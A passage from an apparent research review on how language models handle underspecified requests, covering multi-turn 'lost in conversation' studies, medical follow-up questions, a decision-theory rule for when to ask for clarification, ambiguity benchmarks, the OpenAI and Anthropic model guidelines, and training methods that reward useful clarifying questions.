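A model update may also remove a default that worked before. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Performance fell by more than 20 per cent on 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48 per cent less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. A developer who had tested the May version would have seen no reason to ask for skimmable text, and would then have got it less often from the same prompt.

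### Why developers can't just state everything

Adding requirements to a prompt makes it less underspecified, but models then meet each requirement less often on average. When a prompt stated only one requirement, models met it 98.7 per cent of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 79.7 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. If failures were independent, at most about 5 per cent of GPT-4o's outputs would meet all 19 requirements, since 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

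Some of the requirements conflict. A product description that is easy to skim may break other rules about format. But many requirements were met less often even without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples, for instance, fell by 81.3 per cent.

Yang and colleagues therefore tried leaving some requirements out on purpose. Twenty requirements allow more than a million combinations, so they used a search method that tests a few and uses the results to choose what to try next. With Llama 3.3 70B, the search raised the share of requirements met by an average of 3.8 points and shortened the prompts by more than 40 per cent. A second method, which rewrote the prompt using feedback on each requirement, gained 5.8 points. The paper reports the average of the two, a 4.8 per cent improvement. Both methods gained less than one point on travel advice.

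The shorter prompt omits requirements that the model already meets by default, and those are the ones the next update is most likely to break. Yang and colleagues recommend testing every requirement whenever the model changes, whether or not the prompt states it. That seems right, although it only helps with requirements the developer has thought of.

The study used artificial prompts and did not involve working developers. GPT-4o also helped write the list, and a model may guess requirements that another model came up with more easily than those that matter to a particular business. The 41.1 per cent figure could therefore be too high for real applications.

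### Splitting an instruction into pieces

Users have an advantage over developers, because they can see an answer and add what it missed. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models cope when information arrives this way. One of their instructions is a school maths problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The researchers split it into five pieces:

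1. How long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
3. He can make 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

After the fourth piece, the answer appears to be three hours. The fifth piece is that eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours. A model that has already answered "three hours" has to discard that answer and redo the calculation.

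Laban and Hayashi split 600 instructions for six kinds of task into pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. Each conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out. Nobody told the tested models that the first message was incomplete. The experiment covered 15 models and ran each instruction ten times per model in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

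One of the conditions was a control. It gave the model all the pieces at once, as a list in a single message. If rewording the instruction had lost information or confused the models, scores would have fallen here too. These are the results for GPT-4.1, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces at once | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
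| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling software functions | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all 15 models, scores stayed at 95.1 per cent of the original when the pieces were listed in one message, so most of the drop came from spreading them over several messages. The paper's headline figure is a fall from 90 to 65 per cent. The 90 can't be an average over all six tasks, because no model scored above 55 for describing tables or 32 for summaries even with the original instruction. The detailed results are clearer, with scores on average 39 per cent lower when the pieces came one at a time.

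Scores fell by about the same percentage for stronger and weaker models. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting the instruction in two was enough to cause the problem.

Translation was an exception. The two models tested did no worse when each message added two sentences of a German document than when they had the whole document at once. A new sentence rarely makes the translation of earlier ones wrong, whereas the detail about the melting snowballs changes the whole answer. The difficulty seems to come more from revising an answer than from following a long conversation.

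### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become unable to solve some problems, or that it now solves them only some of the time. Laban and Hayashi separate the two by running each instruction ten times. If S is the set of scores from those runs,

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude is roughly how well the model performs in its good runs, and unreliability is the gap in performance between its good and bad runs.

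Suppose a model averages 60 on ten problems. If it solves six of them every time and the other four never, its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0. If it instead solves nine of them in six or seven runs out of ten and never solves the last, its aptitude and unreliability are both 90, because each of the nine problems has runs that score 100 and runs that score 0.

The results looked more like the second case. When the instruction arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent. Scores on good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

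Making the models less random did not solve this. Setting a value called temperature to zero makes a model nearly always pick the most probable next word. For GPT-4o, this cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points with the full instruction, but left it at around 30 when the pieces came one at a time. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### How an early guess survives

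Laban and Hayashi found that models did better when they first attempted an answer later in the conversation. In the code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. The timing may not explain the whole difference, because some instructions invite an early answer and may also be harder.

The models' answers grew longer with each attempt, and even correct programs were 27 per cent longer than those written from the full instruction. Laban and Hayashi infer that the models kept parts of earlier attempts that the user's later messages had made unnecessary.

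*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real chat. A user asked for code using UMAP, a method for turning complicated data into a simpler map, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", referring to a similar method. The model switched methods but kept the distance measure it had chosen for UMAP, which caused a bug. It wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed from the conversation.

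The user's message was underspecified, since "instead" doesn't indicate which of the earlier choices should stay. Keeping them is often the right default, because a person who says "use the blue paint instead" normally wants the same wall painted. The model went wrong by treating its own choice of distance measure as if the user had asked for it.

### What happens without the model's earlier replies

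If a model's earlier guesses cause the trouble, deleting them should help. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using five models and the same six kinds of task. They first measured how much each model's performance dropped when the instruction came in pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was .137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, .164 for Grok 4.5, .193 for GPT-4o, .211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and .224 for Qwen3-14B.

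These losses look smaller than those of 2025, but the settings differed. Both studies tested GPT-4o, whose average loss over the six tasks was about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second. Comparing models within the newer study is fairer, and there GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o. Newer models have improved, but they still lose a good deal.

Li and colleagues next took the finished conversations and replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose by only .027, from .550 to .577. That is about a seventh of the average loss, so the model's earlier replies can't be the main cause, at least not in a way that replacing them would fix.

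The average effect is small because large effects in opposite directions partly cancel out. In tasks with a right or wrong answer, the deletion turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9 per cent) into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7 per cent) into failures. Function calls improved by .223 on average, while code got worse by .133. The result for code is plausible, because an earlier draft of a program contains work that the model would have to redo without it.

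Some of the rescues may be due to luck, since a model that tries again will sometimes succeed anyway. To check this, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B also write new final answers in 40 conversations with its earlier replies left in place. Deleting the replies still gave much better results, by .358. But these conversations had gone badly to begin with, so the figure doesn't apply to conversations in general.

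They also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, and let the model continue from there. In 63.7 per cent of these conversations, at least one such change improved the result. But most individual replies made no difference, and whether a reply was harmful could not be predicted from how recent it was, so no simple rule, such as "forget everything but the last reply", would identify the ones to delete.

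Models may need less of the conversation history in ordinary chats than these experiments suggest. Huang and colleagues studied logs of real conversations and found that 36.4 per cent of users' follow-up messages made sense without the earlier messages. They gave four models, including GPT-5.2, different versions of the history and had GPT-5 judge the answers. The answers were often as good or better when one-sentence summaries replaced the earlier replies. Removing the entire history, including the user's own messages, made the answers much worse.

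### Repeating what the user has said

Another remedy keeps the history but gathers the user's information into one message. Laban and Hayashi tried it on four of the tasks. GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces came one at a time, 65.3 when every message repeated all the earlier pieces, and 76.6 when everything was restated once at the end. With the original instruction, it scored 93.0. Restating everything at the end is less realistic than repeating it in every message, because an application can't identify a user's last message in advance.

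Laban and Hayashi advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to gather everything they have said so far, and to paste the result into a new conversation. This advice fits the evidence, since models did nearly as well with a list of all the pieces in one message as with the original instruction. However, it relies on the user noticing that something is wrong.

In *SeDT*, Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues (2026) use a program that scores how relevant each of the user's earlier messages is to the task and labels it "confirmed" or "uncertain" before the model gives its final answer. This improved results for three older models on three tasks by up to 37.7 per cent.

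The gain may not come from the labels. One of the examples asks what percentage of a dance class chose hip-hop, when 20 per cent of the students chose contemporary, 25 per cent of the remainder chose jazz and the rest chose hip-hop. The program marks the size of the class as confirmed, although it isn't needed to work out the percentage, and marks as uncertain the statement that the rest chose hip-hop, which is needed. The method also presents all the messages again at the end, so part of the gain may come from the repetition.

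### When the model has to search

Many chatbots search for documents before they answer, and an incomplete message can also spoil that search. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 questions that require several facts across messages. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models and seven search methods. When the search used all of the user's messages so far, scores averaged 11.7 per cent lower than with the full question. Unreliability rose by 47 per cent, while aptitude fell only slightly.

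They included the condition in which all the pieces come at once, and its result differed from the one in 2025. Rewording the question as a list of pieces lowered scores by an average of 5.8 points out of 100 across the seven search methods. Delivering the pieces one at a time did not lower the average further. Scores for keyword search fell most, by 11.7 points from the rewording alone. For example, one piece of a question describes something as made by whoever voices the cartoon character Glenn Quagmire. A person can follow this, but it contains few useful words for a keyword search to match.

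Splitting a question across several messages lowered scores, but the extra searches hid this effect. The system searched again after each new message, so it had more chances to find the right documents. When Handa and Azad compared only conversations in which the system had found all the documents it needed, those with the split question scored 11.6 points lower than those with the question asked all at once.

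The loss also varied a good deal between models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4 points on average, but Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7, although its results became more erratic. Giving information in stages therefore does not always cause a large loss.

### Would real users behave like this?

All these split conversations used a program in place of a person, which can be misleading. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks with the same AI agent that simulated users normally deal with, and compared their behaviour with that of 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, seldom sounded unsure, and quietly changed course after the agent's mistakes, where people would push back. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulators than with people.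 On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The study included participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

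These findings don't transfer directly to the snowball experiment, whose simulated user has almost the opposite fault. It deliberately reveals information piece by piece. Laban and Hayashi concede that this is artificial, but argue that their results probably understate the problem, because the user always supplies everything in the end and stays on topic.

The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A real user who reads "three hours" may say both that the answer is wrong and why, as in "No, you've forgotten that they melt". The simulated user just mentions the melting. Real users may also give most of the details at the start. Laban and Hayashi mention a study by Chang and colleagues in which people had to convey a complete question through a chat window. They gave all of it 34 per cent of the time, so they often left something out, but they were still far from giving one fact per message.

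The split-instruction experiments are therefore good evidence that models handle information badly when it comes late in a conversation, but we can infer little from them about how often this causes problems in ordinary use.

### Medical advice

Incomplete prompts can have serious consequences when people ask chatbots about their health. Patients may not know which details matter, and they may mention an important one only after several messages. These habits can contribute to unsafe outcomes, according to *ThReadMed-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026), which cites *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025).

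Munnangi and Savage avoid simulated users by using conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors answer questions from the public. They collected 2,437 conversations in which a doctor had answered the patient's first question and every follow-up. They gave five models the patients' messages from 238 of these conversations, one message at a time. GPT-4o compared each answer with the doctor's and gave it 100 points if it was correct, 50 if partly correct and 0 if wrong.

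| Model | First question | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 |

By the third question, wrong answers were roughly three times as common as at the start. They also tended to follow one another. GPT-5's next answer was wrong 38.6 per cent of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 6.3 per cent after a correct one.

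To test whether this was the snowball problem, in which one bad answer leads to the next, Munnangi and Savage replaced the models' earlier answers with the doctors' answers and asked the follow-up questions again. Scores should have recovered if earlier mistakes were the cause, but GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, from 59.0 to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama also did worse, and only Claude Haiku clearly improved, by about 4 points. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores decline mainly because follow-up questions are harder. On that view, wrong answers cluster largely because some patients' problems are difficult throughout.

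The control is imperfect because the doctors' answers were much shorter than GPT-5's, averaging 62 words against 386. The swap therefore removed a lot of material along with any mistakes, and some of it may have been useful for the next question, which could explain why scores fell further. But if the models' own errors had been the main cause, removing them should still have helped.

The study also can't show how much harm missing information does. In some follow-ups the patient adds a new symptom, while in others the patient asks what a word means or seeks reassurance, and the scores don't separate them. The study has no version in which the patient gives all the facts in the first message, like the complete instruction in the snowball experiment. Munnangi and Savage suggest that researchers could use their data to test whether a model changes its advice when a patient reveals a pregnancy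 in a later message. A comparison with the same patient mentioning the pregnancy at the start would show how the delay affects the advice.

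## When a system should ask, assume or answer

A chatbot could ask about pregnancy before giving any medical advice. It would then not have to revise its advice if the user later mentioned being pregnant, but it would also ask when the question is irrelevant, as it is for a man with a sprained ankle. Questions take up users' time, and a system has other ways to deal with what a request leaves open.

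Take the question "When does *MasterChef Junior* start in 2018?", about a cooking programme with different dates in the United States and Britain. A system that knows both dates has five options:

- Guess silently, for example by giving the American date.
- State an assumption, by giving that date and adding that it is for the United States.
- Cover both readings, by giving both dates.
- Ask which country the user means.
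- Decline to answer because the question is unclear.

Stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be right than a silent guess, but it lets the user notice when it is wrong. For example, a British user who reads "in the United States" in an answer can see that the system assumed the wrong country.

### When a question is worth its cost

According to decision theory, a system should ask when the expected gain from the reply, called the value of information, outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

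Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Answering the reading that the user meant is worth 1, and answering the other is worth −L, where L measures the harm of a mistake. A system that guesses will pick the likelier reading, so the expected value of its answer is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−L) = 0.7 − 0.3L

If the system asks and the user's reply settles the matter, the answer is worth 1, minus the cost c of asking. Asking is therefore better when

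1 − c > 0.7 − 0.3L, which means c < 0.3(1 + L)

When a wrong answer is useless but harmless, L is 0 and the threshold is 0.3, so the question is worth asking if the burden on the user is less than 30 per cent of the value of a right answer. When L is 9, the threshold is 3, or three times that value.

The threshold is 3, three times the value of an answer, because the formula compares asking only with guessing, and a guess has an expected value of −2 when L is 9. If the penalty for asking were more than 1, the system should decline to answer, which is worth 0.

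More generally, if the most likely reading has probability p, the system should ask rather than guess when c, the penalty for asking, is below (1 − p)(1 + L). If L is 9 and c is 0.2, the system should guess only if it is more than 98 per cent sure what the user means.

The same method can compare all five options. Suppose that asking costs 0.2 and that reading a second answer costs 0.1. Suppose also that users never notice a silent wrong guess but notice a wrong stated assumption nine times out of ten, and that correcting it costs 0.5. The expected value of stating an assumption is then

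0.7 + 0.3 × [0.9 × (1 − 0.5) − 0.1 × L]

| Option | Mild error (L = 1) | Serious error (L = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Guess silently | 0.4 | −2 |
| State an assumption | 0.805 | 0.565 |
| Cover both readings | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

These figures are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. Stating an assumption is about as good as asking when mistakes are mild. It is worse when they are serious, because the user still misses one wrong assumption in ten. Covering both readings is best here because a second date takes only a moment to read. It would do worse if each reading needed a page, and it is impossible when the system must act on only one reading, such as when it emails one of two people called Anna.

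### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the user can answer the question. If a fraction a of users can, and the system has to guess for the rest, the threshold falls to a × 0.3(1 + L). For example, if only one in ten blind users could say which of two photographed bottles they meant, the threshold for a serious error would fall from 3 to 0.3.

The probabilities also have to be accurate. Suppose a model gives the more likely reading a probability of 0.99 when the true figure is 0.7. With L at 9, it calculates a threshold of 0.1, so it guesses instead of asking a question that would reduce the value by 0.2. It calculates the expected value of the guess as 0.9, but the true figure is −2. Instruction-tuned models that always translate an ambiguous phrase the same way would never ask if they used that consistency as a probability.

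A system can only weigh the readings it has generated. The developer who forgot about visas would have given "remind the traveller about visas" zero probability, and a model can miss a reading in the same way. The system also has to estimate L, which may not be clear from the words alone. For "What is this?", L is low when the photograph shows a soup tin and high when it shows a pill bottle.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking

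In 2020, Sewon Min and colleagues published AmbigQA, a dataset of questions that people had typed into Google, taken from the Natural Questions collection. More than half of the questions in AmbigQA had several plausible answers. For each ambiguous question, the dataset provides more specific versions, each with its own answer. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014.

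In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie (2026) used 1,000 of these questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to compare how often models recognise ambiguity with how often they ask about it. Ten models responded to the questions, and another model, GPT-5 nano, checked each response for a clarifying question. Separately, the ten models judged whether each question was ambiguous. The table gives the results as percentages, for models that saw only the question.

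| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that prompted a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3 | 49.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 41.4 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
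| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 |

Eight of the ten models recognised between 60 and about 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions, but none asked about more than 5 per cent of them. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards models for answers people rate as helpful, which does little to encourage them to express uncertainty.

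The middle column makes the recognition of ambiguity look much less impressive. Qwen2.5 14B judged 69.7 per cent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68.2 per cent of the clear ones, so it could hardly tell them apart. The wording of the test may have encouraged this by listing several ways a question can be ambiguous, including a lack of context.

Acting on these judgements would not have helped much. If GPT-4o had asked for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would have done so for 725 of the 1,000 questions. Of those 725, 36 per cent were clear, compared with 42.5 per cent if the questions had been picked at random. Claude Haiku's actual requests for clarification were no better targeted. It made them for 5.4 per cent of the clear questions and 4.9 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Claude Sonnet did better, asking about 0.2 per cent of the clear questions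 and 2.3 per cent of the ambiguous ones.

The low rate of asking also needs some qualification. Su and Cardie say the models were asked to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions. Their categories also don't separate a silent guess from a response that covers several readings, so a model that gave both dates for *MasterChef Junior* would count as having simply answered. And GPT-5 nano's labels are not fully consistent. According to them, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5 per cent of the ambiguous questions, never refused and asked for clarification 0.3 per cent of the time, yet only 91.7 per cent of its responses were labelled as answers without a refusal or a question.

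Giving the models Wikipedia passages along with each question made clarifying questions even rarer. Claude Haiku's rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9 to 2.4 per cent, and GPT-4o's fell to zero. GPT-4o also classified fewer of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when it had the passages (62.4 per cent, down from 80.3), even though a passage can reveal an ambiguity, as an article that mentions three films might for "Who played Annie?" Su and Cardie suspect that models treat the passages as a sign that the question can be answered.

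All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The paper's main text names Claude 3.5 models from 2024, but an appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models from 2025. Newer models may ask more often, though GPT-5.4 still rarely covered every reading of an ambiguous request.

### Should the models have asked?

A low rate of asking is a fault only if the questions would have been worth the user's effort. For trivia, a wrong answer usually does little harm, so L is close to 0. The value of the user's reply also depends on whether the model can answer the question once it is clear. A user who explains which *Annie* they mean and still gets the wrong actress has wasted their time. GPT-4.1 answered only 55 per cent of AmbigQA's specific rewrites correctly. If a model answers a clear question correctly with probability q, the threshold becomes q × 0.3(1 + L), which for GPT-4.1 is about 0.17 when L is 0.

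However, many of these questions have more than two readings. AmbigQA gives an average of 4.3 rewrites for each ambiguous question in the sample. If four readings are equally likely, a guess is wrong three times out of four, and GPT-4.1's threshold rises to 0.75 × 0.55, or about 0.41.

AmbigQA can't show which of these cases is typical, because it lists possible readings without recording how likely people are to mean each one. It also presents the questions without context. Someone who asks about *MasterChef Junior* from a phone in Ohio almost certainly wants the American date, and a system that knows the user's location doesn't need to ask. Some of the dataset's ambiguous questions would therefore not be underspecified requests in actual use.

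The stronger criticism of a model that answers such questions with only a date or name is that it leaves out a few useful words, such as "in the United States". The phrase takes almost no effort to read, and the model can add it without knowing whether the user was in doubt.

### How people handle ambiguity in a building game

People who work together often guess as well. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Chris Madge, Matthew Purver and Massimo Poesio studied 100 typed conversations between pairs of people playing a game in which they build block structures in the video game Minecraft. One player, the architect, can see the target structure but can't touch the blocks. The other, the builder, places them and has to rely on the architect's instructions.

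The players asked 182 clarifying questions and made 218 requests for confirmation, but these hardly ever concerned what an ambiguous phrase referred to. When one architect mentioned "the previous one", the builder guessed wrong about which block that was and fixed it after the architect objected. Another architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the builder went ahead and later had to rebuild a lot.

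Often the ambiguity didn't matter. An architect who types "that's perfect" may mean the last block or the whole structure, but the builder can carry on in either case.

Builders did ask when an instruction lacked a detail they needed. One architect wanted two blocks added to make a T but didn't mention a colour, and the builder asked, "what color blocks?" The decision rule fits this behaviour. The game has six colours, so a guess without any clue is wrong five times out of six. Guessing is safer when a phrase is ambiguous, because it may have only two possible meanings, one of which is usually more likely, and the builder can remove a misplaced block in seconds.

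Builders also had a habit of placing the blocks and then asking "like that?", which none of the tested models did. Checking a guess this way takes little effort, because the architect can see the result and approve it with a word.

Madge, Purver and Poesio gave language models the same conversations up to the ambiguous point. The corpus has 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the scene, such as "the red end" of a row with red blocks at both ends. Llama 3.3 70B asked a relevant question about five of them, while the human builders never did. But the researchers had told the models to ask whenever anything was potentially unclear, so the result doesn't show what the models would do by default. Even with that instruction, Llama missed most of the phrases. A single person judged which questions were relevant, and nobody measured whether an answer would have helped.

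The models' questions also took more effort to answer. The builder asked "what color blocks?" to find out the colour of the T, while the model asked about the colour and then whether it should remove or replace blocks at three sets of coordinates. The cost c therefore depends partly on how a system words its question.

### Should models copy people?

How often the builders asked questions is a poor guide to how often a model should, because the architect was watching and could correct the builders' wrong guesses. By contrast, someone who gets the American date for a British programme won't notice the mistake until they turn on the television, and an agent that has deleted the wrong files may be unable to restore them.

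People sometimes stay silent because they don't realise they have misunderstood. The listeners in Keysar and Henly's experiment were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they had no reason to ask. People do respond to ambiguity in other settings. When Testoni and colleagues asked about "the bus" in a photograph of three buses, people nearly always asked which one or described several.

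A language model can also write out a second interpretation of a request in a fraction of a second, so the only significant drawback is the time the user spends reading it. People work more slowly, and a builder who wrote out two interpretations of every instruction would fall far behind. This is a reason for models to cover more than one interpretation and state their assumptions more often than people do, even where asking a question would be a nuisance.

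Models should adapt as the builders did. The builders guessed when mistakes were easy to see and undo, and asked when they had little information.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions as well as interpret specific instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

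In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one. By his account, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions. If a question is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible readings where it can. It should ask for clarification when needed, or offer a safer alternative.

This guidance focuses on covering the possible readings, which makes sense for a chatbot that mostly answers questions. But "as needed" still leaves the model to judge how likely each reading is and how bad a mistake would be, and the guidance, at least as Mowshowitz describes it, sets no threshold for either.

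Under the Spec, the model should also check with users whose requests are clear but who might not stand by them on reflection, such as a user who wants to send an angry email. The model would ask because the user might later regret sending the email, which is a different reason from not knowing which Anna should receive it.

Such checks could easily become meddling. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model may point out what the user might regret, but the decision stays with the user. The same warning applies to silent guesses, because a model that picks a reading without mentioning it also makes a choice for the user that they can't see.

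Context can make a clarifying question unnecessary. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to infer what people want. According to Mowshowitz, models should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. If a user often asks about British television, the British date would be a reasonable default for *MasterChef Junior*, unless the user has typed "in the US".

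Honesty also applies to assumptions. In Newsroom America's summary of this value, models should be truthful about what they are uncertain of. If a model isn't sure which country the user means and gives one date without naming the country, it falls short of that standard even if the date is right.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for its Claude models, Anthropic generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". It tries to explain the rules it does set, and in most cases it wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out any such rules itself. Applied to unclear requests, this approach would mean weighing the burden of a question against the risk of a mistake in each case, as the decision rule does with numbers.

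Mowshowitz sees a clear contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the latest revision has widened it. The gap looks narrower for unclear requests, because seeking clarification "as needed" takes judgement, and OpenAI also asks for judgement in its own announcement.

An instruction to cover the readings of an ambiguous question is much easier to test than good judgement, because anyone can ask a model the question about *MasterChef Junior* and see whether it gives both dates. But a fixed instruction fits some cases badly. A translator who needs one pronoun can't use a list of readings, and asking doesn't help when the user can't answer. A model that understands why it should ask is more likely to notice such cases.

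Good examples would help with either approach because they can show when to ask and when to guess. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. For unclear requests, a useful example would describe a case where asking and guessing are nearly equally good and identify the detail that makes one better.

Neither document is evidence of how models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

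## How models are trained to ask useful questions

Developers usually train a chatbot on raters' rankings of several possible next replies in a conversation. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the chatbot to produce replies that this model scores highly. This puts clarifying questions at a disadvantage, because their benefit comes in a later reply that the raters never see.

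### Does preference training discourage questions?

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that raters prefer a complete answer, even one that assumes too much, to a question that delays the answer. This would explain why models seldom ask questions, but there is little direct evidence for it.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives a coding example in which a simulated user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies complete code that also removes punctuation and common words, which the user never requested. The other asks about the user's preferences first. A language model acting as judge rated the complete code as more helpful, although it was wrong. This is only one example, and it doesn't show how a person would have rated the replies.

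Zhang and colleagues tested Starling, a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies. They used it to choose among possible clarifying questions and trained three models on its choices. Final answers improved by 2.4 points out of 100 for Llama 2 and 0.7 for Gemma, but worsened by 0.6 for Llama 3, so Starling was evidently not very good at picking useful questions. However, it only compared questions with each other, so the test doesn't show that it would prefer answers over clarifying questions. Measuring how often the same model asks questions before and after preference training would give more direct evidence, but neither study did this.

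### Rewarding what happens next

Zhang and colleagues instead score a question by the answers it leads to. Take "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for three films:

1. The method creates a simulated user for each correct answer.
2. If the model asks "Which film do you mean?", each user replies, and the model answers each of them.
3. The question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected.
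4. A direct answer that names one of the actresses satisfies one user in three, so it scores ⅓.
5. If the scores are equal, the direct answer wins.

The question scores 1 if the model knows all three actresses. If it gets only one right even after the user has named the film, the question scores ⅓ and the direct answer wins. The method therefore rewards a question only if the model can use the reply.

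Models trained this way to ask every time scored between 32.8 and 36.5, 4.4 to 5.6 points better than with Starling's choices. But asking also helped with questions that had only one answer. On these, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. The improvement may instead have come from hints in the simulated user's replies, which GPT-4 wrote with access to the expected answer. The researchers rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow it down without stating it.

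Deciding when to ask proved harder. When a version of Llama 2 could either ask or answer, its choice matched human labels of whether the question was ambiguous in 53.7 per cent of cases. Asking equally often but at random would have matched the labels in 52.1 per cent of cases.

CollabLLM looks further ahead. During training, a language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. The reward for a reply is the average, over these simulated continuations, of

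task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + interactivity

where λ sets the penalty for long conversations and another language model rates the interactivity. In the coding example, looking two or three turns ahead gave the clarifying question a much higher reward than the code.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward. In simulated conversations, the share of its programs that passed their tests rose from 9.3 to 13.0 per cent, and the share of hard maths problems it answered correctly rose from 11.0 to 16.5 per cent. The original model scored 11.0 and 12.5 per cent respectively when it was only told to ask questions. Interactivity in document writing doubled, but this is weak evidence of a benefit to users because the training rewarded interactivity directly.

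### Information gain

A conversation can fail even though the model asked a good question, for example because it then made an arithmetic mistake. Information gain avoids this problem by scoring the question separately. It measures how much the user's reply is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the user wants. If G is the user's goal, x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the reply, then

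information gain = H(G | x) − Σ P(a | Q, x) H(G | x, Q, A = a)

where H is entropy, as in the calculation about the flowers, and the sum runs over the possible replies a.

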